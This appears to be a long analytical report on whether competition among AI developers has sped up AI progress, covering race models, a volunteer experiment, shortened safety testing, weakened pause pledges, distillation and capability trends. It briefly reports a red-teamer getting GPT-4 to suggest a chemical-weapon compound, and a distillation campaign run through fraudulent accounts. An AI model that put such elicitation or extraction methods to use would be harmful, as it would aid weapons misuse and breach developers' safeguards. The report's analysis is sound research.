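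More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

AI developers know a lot about each other's released models but much less about unreleased ones, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table. The leaders' best models were nearly level in mid-2026, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead that small would allow very little safety work. Skimping on safety improves a team's position in that model, but Armstrong and colleagues don't specify how much sooner any team finishes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues later linked safety to timing by assuming that safety work makes teams finish later.

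### An experiment with volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which people recruited online played a simplified race for money. They played in pairs, each running a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player's company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

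After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead when the game ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often.

By these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and only 7 in the 90% group. The 338 participants in the main analysis still chose Unsafe often:

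| Maximum risk of losing everything | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 105 | 136 |
| Share of choices that were Unsafe, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Both predictions failed. They then searched the data for other patterns and found that the clearest was people copying their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%.

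The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Even the copying effect shrinks in the analysis planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe (p = 0.057).

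Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk. An AI disaster would harm many other people, which gives real developers less reason to be careful. But companies have to worry about regulators, lawyers and their reputations, and they have more time and money at stake than the participants, who decided in two minutes for a couple of pounds. The experiment makes it more plausible that a developer would relax its safeguards after seeing a rival do so, but the size of the effect would probably be different.

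### From six months of testing to days

OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for six months before its release. The Financial Times (2023) reported that one of them used the model to suggest a compound that could work as a chemical weapon and, with added software, to find somewhere to have it made. OpenAI used findings like this to block such answers before the wider launch.

Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. It had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM reported in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* that some testers had less than a week and that one of them called this reckless. Sources said OpenAI had cut testing time to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing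 under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Google held the ECI lead when the Financial Times report appeared in April 2025, and OpenAI regained it with o3 five days later.

The change was probably smaller than "six months to days" suggests. OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, and its testers sometimes work on checkpoints, versions of a model still in training. OpenAI maintained that these are nearly identical to the finished product, though a former employee called testing them bad practice. OpenAI had also automated many of its tests, so it could test more in a week in 2025 than in 2022. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

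Automation doesn't address every complaint about the testing. People involved in it told the Financial Times that it had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Some of the most demanding tests require retraining a model to see how much it could help a determined misuser. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave such a result only for GPT-4o.

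More frequent releases would have put pressure on testing even without rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. A small update may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and it didn't mention competitors.

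### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework, published the day before o3's release, also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

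The clause only permits a future change, so it saved no time by itself. But another part of the update reduced what OpenAI had to check under the framework. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules on how models behave and how people may use them. It didn't say how much testing time this would save.

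Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required specific safeguards at each capability level and committed the company to pausing development if they weren't ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one laboratory trial on biological risks took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The think tank RAND, for example, had described its own highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

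Anthropic's other statements put more weight on competition. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic's latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

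Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the abandoned commitments include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious public goals.

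Nobody knows how much time the revision saved. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen", so the company seems to have removed only a possible future delay. That delay could have been very long, because the pause would have lasted until someone achieved a standard of security that is currently impossible.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

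- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The first commitment is close to what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public, which is to use up its lead on safety and then stop. Judging by the record since 2024, that wouldn't allow much time for safety work, because Google's two ECI leads lasted only about three weeks each. Anthropic would also need to know what its rivals had not yet released.

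The second commitment resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han simulated alongside their experiment. A player using it starts with Safe and then copies the opponent. This strategy did best when recklessness carried a 90% risk, while always choosing Unsafe did best at 10%. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which seems the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but it doesn't promise to pause.

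The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but outside experts assigned the index's grades. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

### The race to the top

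Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which a developer that adopts a good safety practice puts pressure on the others to match it. Some evidence since 2023 supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and some companies built similar filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

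This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks anyway. The later weakening of pause pledges suggests that practices spread most easily when adopting them doesn't make a developer fall behind its competitors. Publishing a framework or adding a filter takes some staff and computing power, but a company that pauses could lose customers.

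Developers sometimes give up sales for the sake of safety. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June it released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic held back Mythos while competing closely with OpenAI, which is evidence against the idea that competition always forces developers to release their models. It may have given up fewer sales than it seems, since it was already struggling to serve its customers that spring. A restricted model can also still help its developer build the next one, so restricting access doesn't necessarily slow the developer's own progress on capabilities.

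### How much effort has moved

No frontier developer regularly publishes the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.

Fortune (2024) reported that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this as people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment research, left after disagreeing with the leadership about safety, according to Windows Central.

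These departures reduced OpenAI's safety work, but they didn't add anyone to its capability research. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, which he could do only because OpenAI had a competitor that wanted safety researchers. OpenAI may have filled the vacancies with capability researchers, but the staff numbers don't show whether it did.

Publications, however, show no uniform shift away from safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The first two results would be surprising if all developers were moving effort away from safety. But companies have good reason to publish safety research and keep capability research secret, so the count is a poor guide to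 how they spend their money. Anthropic's falling share may only mean that it now writes more about its products.

### What a shift could do to the pace

Cutting final testing from six months to one week would bring a model's release forward by 25 weeks. At 15 ECI points a year, that would raise the public frontier by about 7 points, a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that OpenAI's models were finished and ready for release throughout the earlier testing period. It is also a one-off gain. Testing now takes days or weeks, so there is little left to cut, and saving another week would add 0.3 points.

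Moving chips or researchers from safety to capability would instead raise the capability trend for as long as the shift lasted. A rough estimate of the effect takes from Gan's model a research share of one half and a research speed that rises with the square root of compute, and assumes that the ECI rises in proportion to research speed.

| Share of all compute moved out of safety work | 1% | 5% | 20% |
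|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute for capability research | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Increase in research speed | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Extra ECI points a year, on top of 15 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

If Gan's figure of 5% of compute for safety research is about right, a developer that dropped that research would speed up by only about 5%. Even a shift of 20% would account for only a quarter of the 1.7-fold speed-up that Mowshowitz sees in public models. Safety work is too small a part of what developers do for dropping it to speed up capabilities much, but doing so could still make the resulting models much more dangerous.

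A pause involves far more resources because it also stops capability research. A six-month halt would mean a loss of 7.5 points, as much as ten years of the 5% shift. If competition has sped up AI by weakening caution, the largest effect is likely to come from pauses that developers would otherwise have made. No frontier developer is known to have halted capability research under one of these pledges before weakening the pledge, so that effect lies mostly in the future, and it depends on whether the companies would have honored their original commitments.

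## How methods spread between developers

Rivals can also save each other work. When one developer finds a better way to train models, others often use something similar within months. They may read about it in a publication or study a model with publicly released weights. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. A developer can also train its own model on the outputs of a rival's model, a technique called *distillation*. A successful product shows that an approach works, even if its developer doesn't publish any details.

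The spread of methods helps followers catch up, but a follower that only draws level with the leader hasn't advanced the frontier. Shared methods advance it only if the follower then overtakes the leader, the leader adopts something the follower has added, or the leader works harder because it has lost its advantage.

Other developers have so far raised the public frontier only a little by overtaking OpenAI. If OpenAI had released the same models on the same dates without any rivals, the public frontier would have been lower on only 169 of the 838 days between Claude 3's release and mid-June 2026. Any larger effect of competition must have come through OpenAI's own models, either because OpenAI learned from other developers or because they pushed it to work faster.

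### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Before answering, o1 wrote out a long *chain of thought*. Two charts showed accuracy rising as OpenAI spent more compute on reinforcement learning and as the model spent more time on each question. OpenAI also published a few examples of the reasoning.

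OpenAI's announcement of o1 left out most of what a rival would need to repeat the result, including the training problems, the learning algorithm and how OpenAI scored the model's attempts. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that software companies still had to pay for the hidden tokens. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the model's thinking.

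Five other developers released reasoning models within 24 weeks:

| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

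According to the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, DeepSeek's preview was already stronger than o1-preview in mathematics and similar in coding, but weaker elsewhere.

Some of these companies had parts of the method before o1 appeared. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the learning algorithm it later used for R1, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that Anthropic was already having its models write hidden reasoning before they answered. For such companies, o1 may have been most useful as proof that the method was worth far more computing power.

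Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had built o1. By December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* offered a roadmap for reproducing it. *o1 a technical primer* considered several possible methods, including a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. It also reported that Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 had used a simpler method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that his models had started to write things like "wait, let me check my work".

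DeepSeek's method turned out to be close to Lambert's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code. Writing $r_i$ for the score of answer *i*, the algorithm then computes

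$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely in future and the others less likely. If four answers are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Because the answers serve as a yardstick for each other, DeepSeek didn't have to train a second large model to judge how well the first was doing. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

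R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added example conversations and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered writing and general questions. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. Taboga cautions that DeepSeek reported most of its cost figures itself and that later analyses questioned them.

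Mark Chen, one of the leaders of the o1 project, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If so, secrecy had protected those ideas for about four months at most.

The method spread much faster after DeepSeek published it. Five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported similar behaviour in a far smaller model they had trained on only 8,000 mathematics problems. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that nearly all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

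Staff moves came too late to explain the early spread of reasoning methods. Several of the people OpenAI named as main contributors to o1, including Shengjia Zhao, joined Meta during its hiring drive in the summer of 2025. By then, five of OpenAI's rivals already had reasoning models on the market.

### What OpenAI took from its followers

OpenAI's clearest borrowing from a later entrant was a way of displaying reasoning. R1 showed its chain of thought to users. When asked on Reddit whether OpenAI would do the same, Altman promised to make its summaries more detailed and added, "credit to r1 for updating us", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. More detailed summaries made the product more useful but didn't make the model more capable.

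Claude 3.7 Sonnet could either answer at once or reason at length, whereas OpenAI sold separate models for quick answers and for long reasoning. OpenAI combined the two in GPT-5 in August 2025, but it can't have taken the idea from Claude 3.7, because Altman had announced the plan 12 days before Claude 3.7 launched. OpenAI may well have used technical ideas from DeepSeek's publication, but it doesn't publish enough about its training for outsiders to tell.

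In March 2025 Google released the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was better than any earlier public model, but OpenAI's o3 surpassed it 22 days later. The public therefore got a better model about three weeks earlier than it would have from OpenAI alone, unless competition also led OpenAI to release o3 sooner. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that Altman said in a Reddit session that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead" than before.

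DeepSeek's earlier algorithm and Lambert's results suggest that another developer would have built reasoning models if OpenAI had not, but nobody can say how soon. A year's delay would have mattered a great deal, because these models may account for much of the acceleration in the capability trend.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 622 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), compared with an estimated 1.2 million for training one from scratch. The saving depends on someone having already trained a stronger model. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and DeepSeek allows anyone to train on R1's outputs.

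OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models without permission. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the step-by-step style of o1's visible answers might be enough to train a rival, even with the raw reasoning hidden, and that OpenAI would struggle to prove copying without DeepSeek's internal data. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that it hadn't copied reasoning examples from OpenAI. But it acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one reviewer, couldn't rule out copying but thought replications by other groups showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without it.

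In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

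Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and it did not estimate how much their models had improved. Even DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges could have been useful. DeepSeek used about as much data to train R1's two reward models, which score answers for helpfulness and safety, on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 labelled examples.

A follower can track a leader closely. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer can catch up quickly this way, but its effort goes into reproducing what Claude can already do. Using Claude as a grader has more potential to advance the frontier, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and a model trained on Claude's judgments could in principle surpass Claude.

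### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight models and the best models is a rough measure of how long the leaders' advances take to reach everyone. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind hadn't been significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

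The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of simulated comparisons. When Edwards and Emberson required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. That fits better with the average difference of 8 ECI points, which is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year. The true gap is larger if the leaders have stronger models they haven't released.

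A steady lag means that followers improve about as fast as the leaders. The lag would look the same whether pressure from followers made the leaders improve faster or followers improved only because the leaders did. Easier copying would shrink the lag in months, but that wouldn't show that the leaders were improving any faster.

### Do developers improve most where they trail?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied whether rivals' strengths influence what developers improve. In their model, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons with rivals as it can. Developer *i*'s payoff is

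$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c(x_i)$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is its skill in capability *k*, $w_k$ is how much that capability counts, σ turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning, and $c(x_i)$ is the cost of its total investment $x_i$. Gaps close over time if developers can still improve substantially wherever they are behind. This condition does much of the work, and Raman and colleagues present it as one that would be sufficient for catching up, without showing that it holds in practice.

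Raman and colleagues used data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for eight categories. Each time a developer's best model changed, they compared the developer's improvement in each category with its previous distance from the best rival. They allowed for each developer's usual improvement in a category and for changes shared by all developers that quarter.

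Across 106 such changes, a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, a coefficient of 0.48. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. If a model's coding rating is low by chance, both its gap and its successor's improvement will look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the published uncertainty in the ratings, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each. Chance alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, so noisy votes can't explain most of the result.

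But a model can also actually be unusually weak in a category, and its successor may simply return to the developer's normal level. The method exaggerates this effect because it estimates each developer's normal level from only about nine releases. A standard formula for such short series gives a coefficient of about 0.3 for ratings that drift at random. The correction for noisy votes doesn't remove this bias.

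Another test by Raman and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If developers closed 48% of the gap to the best rival, the weights for predicting a new model's rating would be 0.52 for its predecessor's rating and 0.48 for the rival's. They estimated the two weights separately and got 0.36 for the predecessor and −0.08 for the rival, with a 95% interval for the rival of roughly −0.31 to 0.15. A stronger rival didn't predict a stronger new model. Developers seem to have been fixing their own models' weaknesses, which they might have done without any competition.

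A ceiling on scores is a less likely explanation for the 0.48, because the ratings are relative and have no maximum. Voters may still find it hard to choose between two very good answers, which would bring the top models' ratings closer together. That could partly explain why the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. It would also fit the finding that catch-up was strongest among the weakest models, although the coefficient stayed positive for the strongest models too.

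### What secrecy costs

Competition gives developers a reason to publish less. In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, data and training method out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Google and Anthropic initially let users read their models' reasoning but switched to summaries in May 2025. Anthropic now looks for signs of distillation in its traffic and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training rivals' models.

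R1 put some pressure on developers to be more open. Shortly after its release, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he favoured publishing more research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In Gan's model, developers would have no motive to race if they published everything, but no leading developer has come close to doing so.

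Secrecy holds back progress much more if it prevents discoveries from spreading than if it only delays them. Suppose three developers each make different discoveries worth 5 ECI points a year. If they shared everything immediately, each would advance by 15 points a year. If every discovery took six months to reach the others, each would still advance by 15 points a year but would always be 5 points lower than with immediate sharing. If half of the discoveries never spread, each would advance by only 10 points a year. Delays do more harm when discoveries build on each other, because a delay in sharing one also delays those that depend on it.

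The most systematic evidence on how much shared methods matter comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares the benchmark scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with the compute used to train them. Efficiency gains common to the whole industry raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have, an increase that takes about 15 months at fivefold annual growth. These gains include methods that several developers found independently, so not all of them came from sharing.

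Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They estimate that larger scale contributed four times as much as shared progress to the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best 2023 model in their data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and about ten times as much as methods specific to one company. If that is right, whether developers share or hide their methods matters less at the frontier than their access to chips.

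The split probably overstates the role of scale. It relies on an outside estimate that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-4.5, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run. But compute remained the biggest factor when Mertens and colleagues left such estimates out. They also excluded reasoning models, whose progress depended on a new method more than that of most models.

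Their results contain a possible sign that sharing has slowed. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the late 2023 to mid-2024 period, and the estimate for the following nine months is no higher. Rivalry at the frontier intensified during those nine months, so developers may have started sharing less. But they also began putting their best ideas into reasoning models at that time, and the data exclude those models.

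Having several developers helps if they try different things. Raman and colleagues found that some keep distinctive strengths and weaknesses for years. Anthropic's models, for example, are consistently weaker in the English category than their overall level would suggest. Luck and experimentation also seem to matter a lot. Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, even after allowing for developer and release date. When results vary this much, more independent attempts should produce a better best model, although one large company could make many of them itself.

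The spread of reasoning models suggests that developers often learn more from each other within months than the roughly 37% needed to make up for splitting the chips three ways. But outsiders can study only the methods that did spread. If OpenAI or Anthropic has found something important that nobody else has managed to copy, it won't appear in this evidence, and the loss from secrecy could be much larger than it seems.

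## What explains the measured acceleration since 2024

If competition sped up AI, capabilities should have improved faster after other developers caught up with OpenAI. By most measures they have, starting some time in 2024. But other changes could also have caused the acceleration. Reasoning models arrived that same year, developers were buying far more chips, and AI systems later began to do some of the research.

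### A bend in the line

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the best ECI scores had begun to rise faster. It scored 149 models released since December 2021, kept the 17 that beat every earlier model, and fitted a line with one bend:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + d\,\max(0,\; t - c)$$

Here *y* is the best score at time *t*, *b* is the slope before the bend, *b* + *d* is the slope after it, and *c* is the date of the bend. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

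A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The odds in favour of the bent line were 13.5 to 1 on one criterion and 5.7 to 1 on the other. These odds are probably too high, because the date of the bend was picked from thousands of candidates and can therefore fit noise more easily than an ordinary parameter can.

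Epoch AI also resampled the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% interval for the size of the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The 90% interval for the date it began is 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to 19 August 2024.

The slope before the acceleration relies heavily on four models from late 2021 and early 2022. They raised the best score by almost 15 points in just over three months. The best score then took two years to rise another 8 points. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The 90% interval for DeepMind's Gopher, for example, runs from 82 to 110. Leaving these models out doesn't change Epoch AI's conclusions much.

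One later point in the December data looks misdated. Gemini 1.5 Pro appears there at 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch AI now lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Correcting this moves the bend by less than a month, to about the start of May.

Growth in METR's time horizon also accelerated, but later and by less. Epoch AI's method dates the acceleration to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every six or seven months over the long run.

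A good part of that difference could come from the choice of tasks. METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the same period using its older, smaller set of tasks. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the growth since 2024 look about a fifth faster. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time itself could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can check.

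### Predicting scores the curves have not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Because a curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, it fitted each one to the early part of each record and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

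Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. On these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On individual measures, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well. If one of those curves is right, there was no turning point in 2024 to explain.

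The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

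More frequent releases don't explain the acceleration. In one version of its test for acceleration, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive record scores so that months with many releases carried no more weight than months with few, and its main conclusions held.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grow by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. At that point, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. Extending the trend line for reasoning models to 3 September gives 165.3, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that day, scored 166. The top score among public models has therefore followed roughly the same straight line for two years.

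METR's measure has risen so far that it is hard to interpret. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, but says the number shouldn't be taken literally. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment.

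The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days. But programming weighs heavily in both measures, so they aren't independent evidence about AI in general.

### Claude 3 in March, the bend in April

The dates seem to favour competition as an explanation at first:

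| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2023 | Start of the 90% interval for the bend in the ECI |
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 |
| 8 April 2024 | Best estimate for the bend |
| 19 August 2024 | End of the 90% interval |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini |
| October 2024 | Best estimate for the change in METR's time horizon |

Claude 3 can't have changed what its rivals were training within five weeks. Even DeepSeek-V3, which was cheap by frontier standards, took 55 days to train. If Claude 3's release led other companies to change their research plans, the results would have appeared in late 2024 or 2025. Rivalry could have had an effect by April 2024 only if it began before Claude 3's release, for example when Google announced Gemini in May 2023.

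Epoch AI's estimate of April 2024 is compatible with a change in September, when the first reasoning model, o1-preview, was released, even though the whole interval around the estimate falls before that release. Epoch AI's method fits a bent line with no breaks, and such a line best fits a sudden jump by starting to rise before it. The method would therefore produce an early date even if nothing had changed until September. On the day of o1-preview's release, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the release.

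### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, progress should have jumped when they arrived. It should also be fastest where a computer can check the answers, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable score. The acceleration should mostly disappear when models can't write out their reasoning.

The first prediction fits the ECI well. The second fits models' quick improvement in mathematics and programming, in contrast to tasks that need judgment. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

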